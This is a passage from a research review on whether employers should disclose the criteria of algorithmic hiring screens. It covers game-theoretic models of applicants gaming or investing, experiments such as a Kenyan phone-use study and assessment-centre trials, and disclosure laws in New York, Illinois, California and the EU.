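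(m/n)K < V < K.

An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), has a numerical case with 100 topics, ten questions and a penalty of 0.5. An announced topic is worth learning if it costs less than 0.5, but a topic that is only one of a hundred possibilities has to cost less than 0.05. Costs vary from 0 to 1 across topics and students. The cost distributions in the example imply these average numbers of topics learned:

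| Costs of learning | School announces the ten questions | School keeps them secret |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly high | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Evenly spread | 5 | 5 |
| Mostly low | 7.5 | 9.75 |

Students learn ten times as much if they know the questions in advance when most of them find learning hard, but when most find it easy, they learn more, and across the whole subject, if they don't know the questions. Lazear thinks this explains why teachers tell young children exactly which ten words will be in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the general area of an exam.

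The school could also announce a longer list and draw its ten questions from it. The exam can impose a total penalty of at most 10 × 0.5 = 5, which the school spreads over the listed topics. If each topic costs 0.2 to learn, a student will learn all ten topics on a list of ten and none on a list of 100. With a list of 24, the expected penalty is about 0.21 per topic, so the student learns all 24. Partial disclosure is better than either extreme here, although one of the extremes is best when costs are mostly high or mostly low.

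### Applying the result to applicants

Students with high costs resemble the low-ability applicants in the two-feature model, who also have higher costs of acquiring a productive feature. But an employer usually has to give both types the same test. Suppose each topic costs 0.04 for the 40 high-ability applicants in a pool and 0.2 for the 60 low-ability ones, with the same ten questions and penalty.

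| Topics the firm lists | Each high-ability applicant learns | Each low-ability applicant learns | All 100 applicants together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten it will ask about | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 2,400 |
| All 100 | 100 | 0 | 4,000 |

The vaguest test leads to the most learning, all of it by high-ability applicants. It also separates the two types, since high-ability applicants can answer every question and low-ability applicants can answer none. If the firm announces its ten questions, everyone answers them correctly and the firm learns nothing about ability from the interview. But this advantage is fragile. If each topic cost high-ability applicants 0.06 instead of 0.04, nobody would learn anything for the vaguest test.

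Lazear's result doesn't justify hiding a proxy. Every topic in his model is worth knowing, so uncertainty about the questions can lead students to learn more useful material. But an applicant who doesn't know which hobby a screen rewards may take up several hobbies without getting better at the job.

In the main analysis, Lazear also treats the penalty for a wrong answer as fixed. In hiring, the penalty depends on what the employer infers from the answer and on how other applicants do. If the firm has announced its questions, a correct answer is weak evidence that the applicant knows anything else.

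### Shortlists that only some applicants act on

A firm may care more about hiring the right applicants than about how much they learn. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer that wants to classify applicants accurately and can publish any true statement that narrows down what its rule might be, such as which features count or the weight on one of them. In one example, a technology firm tells candidates that its interviews will include questions on lists and binary trees. Applicants rule out the possible rules that contradict the statement, then prepare if the better chance of passing is worth the effort.

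A simple example shows why partial disclosure can work better than full disclosure or silence. Suppose an interview tests one of ten topics and the job is worth 1. Preparing a topic costs a qualified applicant 0.2. An unqualified applicant can memorise enough to pass, at a cost of 0.4 per topic.

| Topics on the published list | Chance that each comes up | Who prepares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Everyone |
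| 2 | 50% | Everyone |
| 3 | 33% | Qualified applicants only |
| 4 | 25% | Qualified applicants only |
| All 10 | 10% | Nobody |

With a list of three, a qualified applicant can be sure of passing with an effort of 0.6, but an unqualified one would need 1.2, which is more than the job is worth. The list therefore works like the education requirement in Spence's example. It makes the firm's screening accurate, but qualified applicants have to prepare more, since an effort of 0.2 would have been enough if the firm had named the topic. The extra preparation is wasted unless the other two topics are useful at work. Cohen and colleagues treat all such effort as gaming.

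In Cohen and colleagues' model, hiring decisions under the best partial disclosure are at least as accurate as under full disclosure, but only because full disclosure is one of the options. To find the best one, the employer has to know what applicants already believe and what preparation costs them. In this example, listing two topics would pass everyone and listing six would pass nobody. They prove that even with this knowledge, the problem is computationally intractable for arbitrary beliefs, though they give an efficient method for applicants who consider a finite set of possible rules equally likely.

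### Keeping the weights uncertain

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended hiding the content of civil service selection tests so that candidates would have to study everything. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite Bentham's argument and examine when it holds. Their model is about pay, not hiring. A worker divides effort between two tasks and earns an amount that depends on measured performance in each. One task is easier for the worker, and only the worker knows which:

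cost of effort = ½ × (effort on the easier task + λ × effort on the harder task)²,

where λ is at least 1. The employer wants balanced effort, and values an extra unit on the neglected task δ times as much as an extra unit on the other.

If the employer publishes equal weights, every worker ignores the task they find harder. Paying more for that task would fix this, but the employer doesn't know which task each worker finds harder. It could offer two pay formulas and let workers choose, but some would choose the one that pays more for the task they already find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear formulas can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

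Suppose the employer instead announces that it will toss a coin to decide which task to pay for. Someone who worked on only one task might earn nothing for it, so a risk-averse worker does some of each as insurance. The formulas in the model give these efforts when λ is 1.2:

| Scheme | Worker's risk aversion | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rate of ½ for each task | Any | 0.50 | 0 |
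| Coin toss between a rate of 1 and a rate of 0 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Same coin toss | 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Same coin toss | 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The employer has to pay workers more to accept the risk. Suppose risk aversion is 4, δ is 3, and the errors in measuring the two tasks are unrelated, with a variance of 0.02. After paying for effort and risk, the employer earns 0.053 from the coin toss and at most 0.046 from any published linear scheme, even with a choice of formulas.

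The coin toss always does worse if the employer knows which task each worker finds easier, if workers find both equally easy (unless measurement errors are perfectly correlated), or if workers are not risk-averse enough to work on both. It also does worse if δ is no greater than λ, because balance is then not worth what must be given up to achieve it.

Ederer and colleagues prove that keeping workers uncertain about the pay rule is better for the employer in three situations, provided the employer values balance between the tasks enough. In the first, workers have only a slight preference between the tasks. In the second, workers are very risk-averse and the employer measures performance precisely. In the third, the measurement errors are very small or almost the same for both tasks, so the employer loses little by basing pay mostly on one of them.

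The employer's ability to commit to the weights in advance matters less here than in the models of published rules. The outcome is the same if the employer chooses the weights while people are working, and at least as good for the employer if it chooses them after seeing the results.

It is less clear that uncertain weights would lead applicants to balance their preparation. If a job pays a fixed wage, an applicant cares only about their overall chance of getting it, however risk-averse they are. If each point on a test adds the same amount to that chance, tossing a coin between two sets of weights has the same effect as publishing their average, and the applicant works only on the easier test. Ederer and colleagues note a similar limit in an earlier model by MacDonald and Marx, in which effort changes the probability of doing well. Applicants again have a reason to balance their preparation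 if each additional point raises their chance of a job by less than the one before.

### Weights that make studying worthwhile

In that model, no single activity improves performance on both tasks, but Kleinberg and Raghavan analyze cases where one does. In their classroom example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score, and an hour of copying homework answers from the internet adds 3 points to the homework score.

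Cheating is the quickest way to raise the test score and copying is the quickest way to raise the homework score. But a student who wanted to match an hour of studying on both would need 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. The teacher can therefore get students to study by giving enough weight to both scores. If scores rise in proportion to effort, an hour of each activity adds this much to the final grade:

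| Weight on the test | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 80% | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Studying is the best choice when the weight on the test is between one-third and two-thirds. In general, weights that induce studying exist only if

(points from studying ÷ points from cheating) + (points from studying ÷ points from copying) ≥ 1,

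where each ratio refers to the score that both activities raise. In the example the sum is 4/3. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, it would be 0.8, and no rule that rewards higher scores could get students to spend all their time studying.

If a firm judges applicants only on interview answers, they may similarly memorise answers. Giving real weight to a take-home assignment as well may lead them to learn the material. The rule can be simple. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some rule that rewards higher scores can induce the effort an employer wants, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

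The disclosure doesn't have to be exact either. In the classroom example, a teacher who said only that the test counts for between 40% and 60% of the grade would get the same effort from students as one who gave the precise figure. But students who wrongly believed that only the test counted would cheat.

### When applicants guess the rule

If a firm doesn't disclose its rule, applicants may try to infer it from earlier decisions, and small mistakes can then have large effects. In the earlier example, coaching can raise a score by up to 10 points, so a published cutoff of 70 admits exactly the good candidates, who score at least 60 without coaching. Now suppose the cutoff is secret and every applicant makes the same guess.

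| Cutoff applicants believe in | Who buys coaching | Good candidates the firm rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (correct) | Those from 60 to 70 | None |
| 68 | Those from 58 to 68 | All those below 70 |
| 72 | Those from 62 to 72 | Those below 62 |

When applicants guess 68, candidates below that score pay for just enough coaching to reach it, and then fail. Those between 68 and 70 think they are safe and don't buy any. This two-point error leads the firm to reject every good candidate who needed coaching. Guessing too high does less damage, though candidates between 70 and 72 buy coaching they don't need.

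Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as the increase in the firm's error rate when people respond to a guess at its rule instead of the rule itself.

They show that secrecy changes outcomes only for people who would have passed under disclosure. Secrecy can therefore improve accuracy only by excluding people whom the firm would have accepted by mistake. If the share of applicants rejected because of secrecy is more than twice the firm's error rate under disclosure, most of those rejections must be new mistakes, so secrecy makes the firm less accurate. Secrecy can make the firm more accurate if a published rule would have let in many unqualified people.

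Ghalme and colleagues also simulated these responses with data on 20,222 loans from the lending platform Prosper. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few past decisions, and by about 4 points even when each applicant had seen 4,096. With few decisions to learn from, roughly half of the qualified borrowers did not get a loan they would have got under disclosure.

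The loss from secrecy is partly due to the firm's mistake of designing its rule as if applicants knew it and then hiding it. Ghalme and colleagues show that a firm able to predict applicants' guesses about the rule could design the rule around them. But a firm that keeps its rule secret cannot easily find out what applicants believe about it.

### When some applicants know more than others

Applicants also differ in whom they can learn from. Ghalme and colleagues describe a borrower in the simulation who already qualified for a loan, but whose contacts had nearly all been refused. Misled by their results, the borrower changed the application and was refused too.

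Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, model groups whose members learn from one another. People can infer how much a feature counts only if members of their group differ in it. If everyone in the group has a degree, their results won't show how much a degree counts.

In one example, each unit of the first, second and third skills a person acquires adds 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 to their quality, respectively. One group can learn how the screen weights the first and third skills, and the other group can learn how it weights the second and third. People put effort into a skill in proportion to the weight they think the screen gives it.

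| Rule | What people know | Total improvement in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Weights equal to each skill's true value | Each group knows two weights | 1.11 |
| Equal weights of 0.58 | Each group knows two weights | 1.15 |
| Weights equal to each skill's true value | Everyone knows all three weights | 2.00 |

An employer that can't inform everyone does best by giving extra weight to the third skill, which both groups know about, even though it is worth the least. Telling everyone the whole rule would help far more.

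Partial knowledge can even lower a group's quality. In another example from Bechavod and colleagues, only the second of two features affects quality. The rule that produces the most improvement overall puts a negative weight on the first feature, because of how the first group responds. The second group knows only about that negative weight, so it reduces the first feature. For this group the two features tend to move together, so the second falls too. The first group's improvement is about 13 times as large as the second group's decline, so an employer looking only at the total would miss the harm.

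This requires the groups to differ in how easily they can change their features. When one group's costs are a multiple of the other's, unequal knowledge can't make either group worse, though one may improve much more than the other. If everyone knows the full rule, an employer that weights each feature by its true value can't make any group worse.

A vague announcement can affect two groups differently even when both receive the same information. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models an employer that reveals its weights with random errors to two groups, one of which finds it harder to change its features. The table uses the paper's example parameters to show the average gain, after costs, for people who treat the announced weights as exact.

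| Typical error in the announced weights | Gain for the low-cost group | Gain for the high-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.13 |

The low-cost group loses more from the errors because its members can more easily act on them. The errors eventually make the two groups equal, but only by wiping out nearly all of both groups' gains. Avasarala and colleagues find that when people know the announcement is unreliable and combine it with their prior beliefs, the gap between the groups stays bounded and is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency. A smaller gap doesn't by itself show that vagueness has helped anyone.

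### Knowing that the test works

An employer can also keep its questions secret and disclose how well they detect real understanding. In *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, Pal and Park (2026) study young researchers who can either learn their field deeply or use AI to produce papers without understanding them. Recruiters see how many papers an applicant has and whether the applicant passes a test such as an interview. Applicants with deep understanding always pass, while the rest fail with probability τ.

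Consider applicants with high potential, who produce many papers either way. Suppose recruiters hire those who have many papers and pass the test. If the job is worth W and deep study costs δ_H more than shallow study, deep study leaves the applicant with W − δ_H. Shallow study gives an expected (1 − τ)W, so deep study is worthwhile only if

τW ≥ δ_H.

With the paper's illustrative values of W = 1, δ_H = 0.2 and τ = 0.9, an applicant nets 0.80 from deep study and 0.10 from shallow study. But an applicant who thinks the test catches only 15% of shallow candidates would expect 0.85 from shallow study and choose it. Pal and Park conclude that a test must be both accurate and known to be accurate. Applicants in the formal model know τ exactly, so Pal and Park are extending the condition to mistaken beliefs, not proving a separate result about them.

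Wang finds the opposite for a secret proxy, which on the whole discourages investment when applicants overrate it. Able applicants can rely on an accurate test of understanding only if they have studied. A firm that wants applicants to invest therefore has reason to publicise the accuracy of a skills test, but not of a proxy.

Publicity works only if recruiters use the test results. If many papers are enough to justify hiring someone who fails the test, nobody in the model studies deeply, however accurate the test is. Even when recruiters care about understanding, applicants can still end up not studying deeply. Those who pass have then only been lucky, so recruiters have no reason to hire them, and applicants have no reason to study. Pal and Park argue that departments would have to break this cycle together, by committing in advance to reward applicants who show that they understand their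 field.

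## Experiments in which people are told how they will be assessed

In several experiments, researchers have tested how people respond to a disclosed rule by explaining an assessment to some participants, chosen at random, and not to others. None of these experiments used an employer's screen that rewards both a skill applicants could learn and a proxy they could copy. The most detailed one was about phone use in Kenya.

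### Paying people to use their phones like a high earner

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that predict repayment from a borrower's phone habits, and some borrowers have learned to change those habits. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) set out to measure this kind of gaming among 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they built an app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to traits it predicted, such as income or intelligence.

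The app set a new challenge each week. In the challenges most like a hiring screen, it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified the participant as, for example, a high earner. When the formula was secret, participants learned only the trait and the reward. When it was disclosed, they also saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to see what different numbers of calls and texts would earn them. An example in the online appendix of Björkegren and colleagues (2026) pays 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

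Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so the experiment measures gaming, not investment. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this limit in an earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), noting that their model does not cover a student who learns something by studying for a test.

When participants didn't know the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour across all the challenges went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. Many of these estimates are imprecise, but they fit the simulations by Ghalme and colleagues, in which borrowers who had to guess a lender's rule often guessed wrong.

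### Estimating the cost of gaming

To design a rule that holds up under disclosure, Björkegren and colleagues needed to know how much each behaviour would change if it paid. They first recorded what participants did in weeks when their behaviour didn't affect their pay. They then assigned rewards for single behaviours at random, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, and measured the change. They assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change:

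cost = ½ × c × (change)².

A participant who earns r for each extra action keeps going until one more would cost r, so

change = r/c.

A behaviour that changes a lot for a small reward therefore has a low c. The last column of the table is calculated from this formula for a typical participant without advanced technical skills.

| Behaviour | Estimated c (US cents) | Extra actions in a week at 1 cent each |
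|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |

Texts are easy to send, whereas receiving a call takes someone else's cooperation. Björkegren and colleagues also found that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as people at the 10th. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming harms prediction because of such differences, since the app can't correct for it by subtracting the same number of texts from everyone's total.

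With these estimates, Björkegren and colleagues calculated the weights that would predict best once participants responded to them. The standard rule for income, which is not adjusted for gaming, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The adjusted rule deducted 0.11 cents but kept most of the weight on calls, which are harder to fake.

A simpler approach is to drop the behaviours that are easiest to fake, but this discards useful information and did worse in simulations than adjusting the weights. Another approach is to keep the rule secret and retrain it as people adapt. In simulations, retraining came close to the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

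Few employers could run a similar experiment on their applicants, but they could ask people which features are easy to fake. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, some of them experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, a rule for income based on the guesses would have achieved about four-fifths of the improvement predicted for the adjusted rule. For intelligence, the guesses did not help.

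### What disclosure cost in accuracy

Björkegren and colleagues measured accuracy by the typical gap between what the app paid a participant and what it would have paid based on the person's true income, intelligence or other trait. The table shows this gap averaged over all the traits.

| Rule | Error under secrecy | Error under disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

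Disclosing the standard rule increased the error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Disclosing the adjusted rule instead produced an error 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule (standard error 4.2 points). For a firm that already used the adjusted rule in secret, disclosure would increase the error by about 11%, because the firm would start from a lower error.

The 23% figure may be too high for a typical rule. Björkegren and colleagues chose traits partly because the standard and adjusted rules for them differed, which favours traits whose standard rules are easy to game. For income alone, disclosing the standard rule raised the error only from $3.55 to $3.68, well within sampling error. But phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so the rule had little accuracy to lose. Participants also had less than a week to respond and could earn at most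 $10. Applicants with months to prepare for a job worth far more would probably game a rule harder.

The method also lets a firm predict a rule's error under disclosure before disclosing anything. Björkegren and colleagues' model predicted that the disclosed adjusted rule would have an error 9.8% above that of the secret standard rule, close to the actual 9.3%. But it predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, and the actual error was $4.64. A firm could probably rely on such a model to choose between rules, but not to predict how large a gameable rule's error would be.

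The experiment measures only one part of Wang and colleagues' analysis of profit, the information an employer loses when people copy the proxy. Data on phone use can't show whether extra investment would make up for that loss.

### Telling candidates what an assessment centre rates

Industrial psychologists were studying disclosure long before employers used algorithms. Much of their work concerns assessment centres, in which candidates complete several exercises while human assessors rate them on dimensions such as analytical or organisational skill. In an international survey published in 2009, 43% of assessment centres told candidates about the dimensions, up from 29% about a decade earlier (Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues, *Transparency of Assessment Centers*, 2016).

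Ingold and colleagues ran simulated assessment centres for people who worked part-time and would soon be applying for a new job. They told some participants which dimensions the assessors would rate and left the others to work it out. They also obtained job performance ratings from each participant's supervisor, which no earlier study of this question had done. The assessors' ratings predicted job performance better when participants had not been told the dimensions.

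This was not because disclosure raised everyone's scores. Ingold and colleagues report that most of the few earlier studies found no difference in average performance. In one of two studies in *The Transparent Assessment Centre*, 99 students knew the dimensions and 50 did not. The two groups had similar average ratings, except that those who knew scored slightly higher on "sensitivity".

Disclosure can make the ranking of candidates less accurate without changing their average score. Suppose four candidates would score 4, 3, 2 and 1 without knowing the dimensions being assessed, and their performance at work follows the same order. If learning the dimensions changed their scores to 3, 4, 1 and 2, the average would still be 2.5, but the correlation with their order at work would fall from 1 to 0.6. An employer that checked only whether disclosure had inflated its scores would miss this.

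Ingold and colleagues expected such a result because employees rarely know in advance what a situation at work will demand. Candidates who know the dimensions may behave in ways they wouldn't on the job, such as talking up their analytical skills because they know assessors are rating those skills. In support of this explanation, participants' self-promotion was more positively related to their job performance when they did not know the dimensions.

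Keeping the criteria secret may also give employers useful information, because the ratings then partly reflect how well people can work out what is being assessed. Ingold and colleagues cite research showing that people who are better at this in assessment centres also tend to get better ratings from their supervisors. In a 2013 study by Jansen and colleagues, assessment centre ratings no longer predicted job performance once the researchers had accounted for this ability. Disclosing the criteria makes the ability less important, so the ratings reflect it less.

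This finding gives some support to Wang's view that a secret proxy is correlated with ability because able applicants are more likely to find the feature that counts. But inferring what an assessor wants from an exercise is quite different from guessing that an algorithm favours chess clubs. An employer has more reason to reward the first, because it resembles things people do at work, such as working out what a client cares about.

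Other studies have had mixed results, and they used substitutes for job performance. Ingold and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Kleinmann in which ratings from one assessment centre predicted performance in a second one better when participants had not been told how they would be assessed. In a 2001 study by Smith-Jentsch and colleagues, assessors rated how directive participants were in a flight simulation. A year later, participants reported how directive they were in the cockpit. The ratings matched these reports more closely for participants who had not known they were being rated on directiveness.

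In *Transparency in Structured Interviews* (2008), Klehe, König and colleagues ran two studies in which they told some interviewees which dimensions the interview assessed. Ingold and colleagues report that in the second study, disclosure did not affect how well the interview predicted performance in an assessment centre. Any harm from disclosure may therefore depend on the type of assessment. Interviewees describe how they would act or have acted, while candidates in an assessment centre have to act, and disclosure may affect descriptions and actions differently.

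In the second study in *The Transparent Assessment Centre*, which involved real job applicants, disclosure improved construct-related validity, meaning the ratings better reflected the separate dimensions they were supposed to measure. An employer that wants to give candidates useful feedback may value this even if the ratings don't predict job performance any better.

Ingold and colleagues also tested whether participants who knew the dimensions felt they had a better opportunity to perform, and found no evidence that they did. A common argument for disclosure is that it gives candidates a fairer chance to show what they can do.

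All these experiments measure how candidates present themselves, not how much they invest in their skills. Candidates who learn during the assessment that it covers presentation skills can try to present well that day, but they have no time to become better presenters. The assessed dimensions are mostly skills that matter at work, so telling candidates months in advance might have a different effect. The results are a reason for employers to be cautious about last-minute disclosure.

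### Telling applicants only that an AI will assess them

Some laws now require organisations to disclose that they use AI to assess people, but not what the AI rewards. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) studied the effect of this minimal disclosure by comparing how people described themselves when they expected an AI or a human to assess them. The University of St. Gallen, where two of the researchers work, puts the total at twelve studies, including real job applications and online experiments, with 13,342 participants.

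People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. According to the Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where one of the researchers works, they did so because they believed this is what AI values most. The studies measured how people presented themselves, and the results don't suggest that anyone became more analytical.

These applicants were responding to a rule they had imagined. Suppose a firm's screen for nurses gives most weight to empathy. An applicant who learns only that the screen is an AI may play down their empathy and fail as a result. The firm would then have been better off saying nothing or disclosing that empathy counts most. Applicants may also make different guesses about the rule. If only those who had read about AI hiring exaggerated their analytical side, the screen would partly be selecting people for what they had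 read.

In an article for managers, *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), Goergen and colleagues recommend that companies be open about what their AI evaluates and check regularly whether candidates are becoming more alike. Openness would correct applicants' mistaken guesses about the criteria, but applicants who know the criteria can also tailor their answers more precisely, as participants in Kenya did with their phone use. The comparison between AI and human assessors doesn't show which effect would be larger.

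### Telling people their scores

Disclosing a score can change the behaviour that the score is supposed to predict. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, give the example of a manager who hires an applicant and then reveals that an algorithm had predicted poor performance. In an experiment with five treatment conditions, they studied whether people who learn such a score change their behaviour to match it. Participants' earnings depended on how they behaved and how truthfully they reported their beliefs.

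Bauer and Gill found that disclosing wrong scores moved people's behaviour towards those scores. They offer two explanations. A score may act as an anchor, a first reference point for normal behaviour from which people adjust too little. The score may also give people an excuse. A new employee who knows that the manager saw a low score and hired them anyway can decide that the manager doesn't expect much.

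When the decision-maker had overridden the score, people moved towards it if it came from an algorithm but not if it came from a human expert. Bauer and Gill attribute this to different beliefs about why someone would overrule an algorithm and why they would overrule an expert.

This response is closer to a change in effort than to gaming or investment, because the decision has already been made, so changing one's behaviour can't affect it, and nobody acquires a skill. The danger for an employer is that a person with a wrongly low score performs badly because of it. The score then seems correct in the firm's records, and an algorithm retrained on them will repeat the mistake. If an algorithm predicts better after disclosure, the employer should therefore check whether it is better at separating high- and low-ability applicants, as in Wang and colleagues' model, or whether employees are conforming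 to their scores.

### Willingness to be judged by an algorithm

Disclosure may also affect whether people accept an algorithm's judgement. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler studied this in an online experiment in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (2022). Participants in the role of workers did two tasks and a "job task" that combined the two. Each worker then chose whether a participant in the role of a manager or an algorithm would decide between them and another worker.

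In the published version of *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, workers chose the algorithm more often when they knew it did not use their gender to predict performance. Both the algorithm and what workers knew about it changed. The result therefore suggests that an employer whose algorithm ignores gender would benefit from saying so, but not that explaining any algorithm makes people more willing to accept it.

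The experiment uses a choice with real consequences to measure attitudes, but it does not measure gaming or investment. Attitudes could still affect an employer's profit by changing who applies, an effect that Wang and colleagues' model leaves out.

### What a trial of investment would need to measure

As of late 2026, no experiment appears to have disclosed an AI screen's criteria to randomly chosen job applicants and followed them long enough to see whether they acquire new skills. The central prediction of the two-feature model therefore remains untested.

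A trial could test the model with three groups of applicants. In the example of the statistics course and the chess club, the firm would tell the first group nothing new, the second that the course counts, and the third that both the course and the club count. Comparing the first two groups would show whether applicants invest more simply because they learn that an employer values the course. Comparing the second and third would test the model's more surprising prediction, that more people take the course when the firm also reveals that the club counts.

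The firm would have to assign whole vacancies, rather than individual applicants, to these groups. In the model, the club stops helping applicants because everyone joins it and the employer stops relying on it. If only a few applicants to each vacancy knew about the club, membership would still help predict ability, and those few could join the club and skip the course. The employer would also need to be free to change its rule once applications arrived, unless the aim was to test a model in which the employer commits to its rule in advance. Applicants would need to hear about the criteria months before the deadline to have time to take a course.

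Researchers would need to test applicants' statistical skills before the disclosure and again when they apply, rather than only count how many take the course or join the club, because some may pass the course without learning much. The test results should not affect hiring, since applicants would otherwise have a reason to game the test as well. The first test would also give some indication of who already had high ability, which researchers need in order to measure how disclosure affects each type.

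To measure welfare, researchers would need to record how much time and money all applicants, including those the firm rejected, spent on courses and clubs. They should also record who applied, in case disclosure attracted some people and put others off.

Job performance is harder to compare, because the firm would hire different people under each kind of disclosure. If those hired under disclosure performed better, they might have learned more, or the firm might have chosen better. The firm could separate these explanations by hiring a few applicants from each group at random. Comparing the performance of these random hires would show the effect of disclosure on the whole applicant pool, without the effect of selection.

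Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 20% of applicants normally take the course and disclosure raises this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 applicants in each group if they assigned people individually. They would need more if they assigned whole vacancies, because applicants to the same vacancy tend to be alike. With 100 applicants per vacancy and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, each group would need about 1,700 applicants, or 18 vacancies.

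Detecting the effect on skill would be much harder. If the course raises skill by half a standard deviation and disclosure leads an extra 10% of applicants to take it, average skill rises by only a twentieth of a standard deviation. Detecting that would take about 6,300 applicants per group, even before allowing for similarity among applicants to the same vacancy. Running two trials would be more practical. One could measure how many more people take the course because of disclosure, and the other could offer the course to people at random and measure how much it improves their work. Multiplying the two results would give a reasonable estimate of the effect on productivity if people who take the course to pass a screen learn as much from it as people who take it because someone offered them a place.

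## Disclosure and gaming in real screening systems

Outside experiments, employers mostly disclose what the law requires. As of late 2026, the main laws on hiring algorithms require employers to disclose that they use an algorithm and, in some places, what it assesses. None requires employers to publish weights or a cutoff, so none produces the full disclosure that Wang and colleagues' model assumes.

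### What the law makes employers tell applicants

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law to require bias audits of hiring algorithms. At least ten business days before screening with an automated tool, an employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use one, and which "job qualifications and characteristics" the tool will assess. Candidates can also ask what type of data the tool collects and where the data come from. The yearly audit, which the employer must summarise on its website, compares selection rates by sex and race but doesn't show what the tool rewards.

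A notice can probably meet these terms and still leave the screen secret in the model's sense. The firm hiring data analysts could write that its tool assesses "analytical ability" and never mention chess clubs. If the notice did name both the club and the statistics course, applicants would have time in ten business days to join the club but not to take the course. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers can instead post one notice on their careers page that isn't specific to any position. Applicants might see it months before a suitable job opens, but it would give them little idea of what that job requires.

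Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to notify people when they use AI in hiring decisions. An older Illinois law on video interviews also requires employers to explain beforehand how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates.

Starting in January 2027, businesses must comply with California's privacy regulations on automated decisions. The regulations cover systems that replace or nearly replace human judgement. Businesses must describe in advance how the system works and which categories of personal information affect its output. They must also explain the logic behind a person's result if that person asks, though they can withhold trade secrets.

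The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. It suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed with different data.

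That explanation could be more useful to an applicant than a formula. Someone who learns that chess club membership would have got them an interview knows to join a chess club, even though the firm has published no weights. If the missing feature was the statistics course, the same explanation would encourage investment instead. The explanation comes after the decision, so it can affect only the applicant's later applications and those of friends.

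The EU's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk. It requires employers to tell applicants when they use one, and it gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them. The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those on hiring to as late as December 2027.

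| Rule | Fact of use | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes | Characteristics the tool assesses | No |
| Illinois | Yes | General types, for video interviews only | No |
| California privacy regulations | Yes | Categories of personal information | No, but the logic of a person's own result on request |
| GDPR | Yes, for fully automated decisions | Which of a person's data counted, and how | Not the formula |
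| EU AI Act | Yes | Main elements of a person's own decision | No |

If applicants learn only that an employer uses AI, they have to guess what it rewards, as in the studies by Goergen and colleagues. If they also learn which characteristics it assesses, their situation is closest to the partial disclosure that Cohen and colleagues analyze. None of these laws requires an employer to follow a rule it has announced, so the commitment models fit only employers that bind themselves in some other way.

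### How many employers comply

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched for the disclosures of 391 employers in the first months of New York City's law and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the same study, counts only the 267 employers that had open jobs in the city and reports 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

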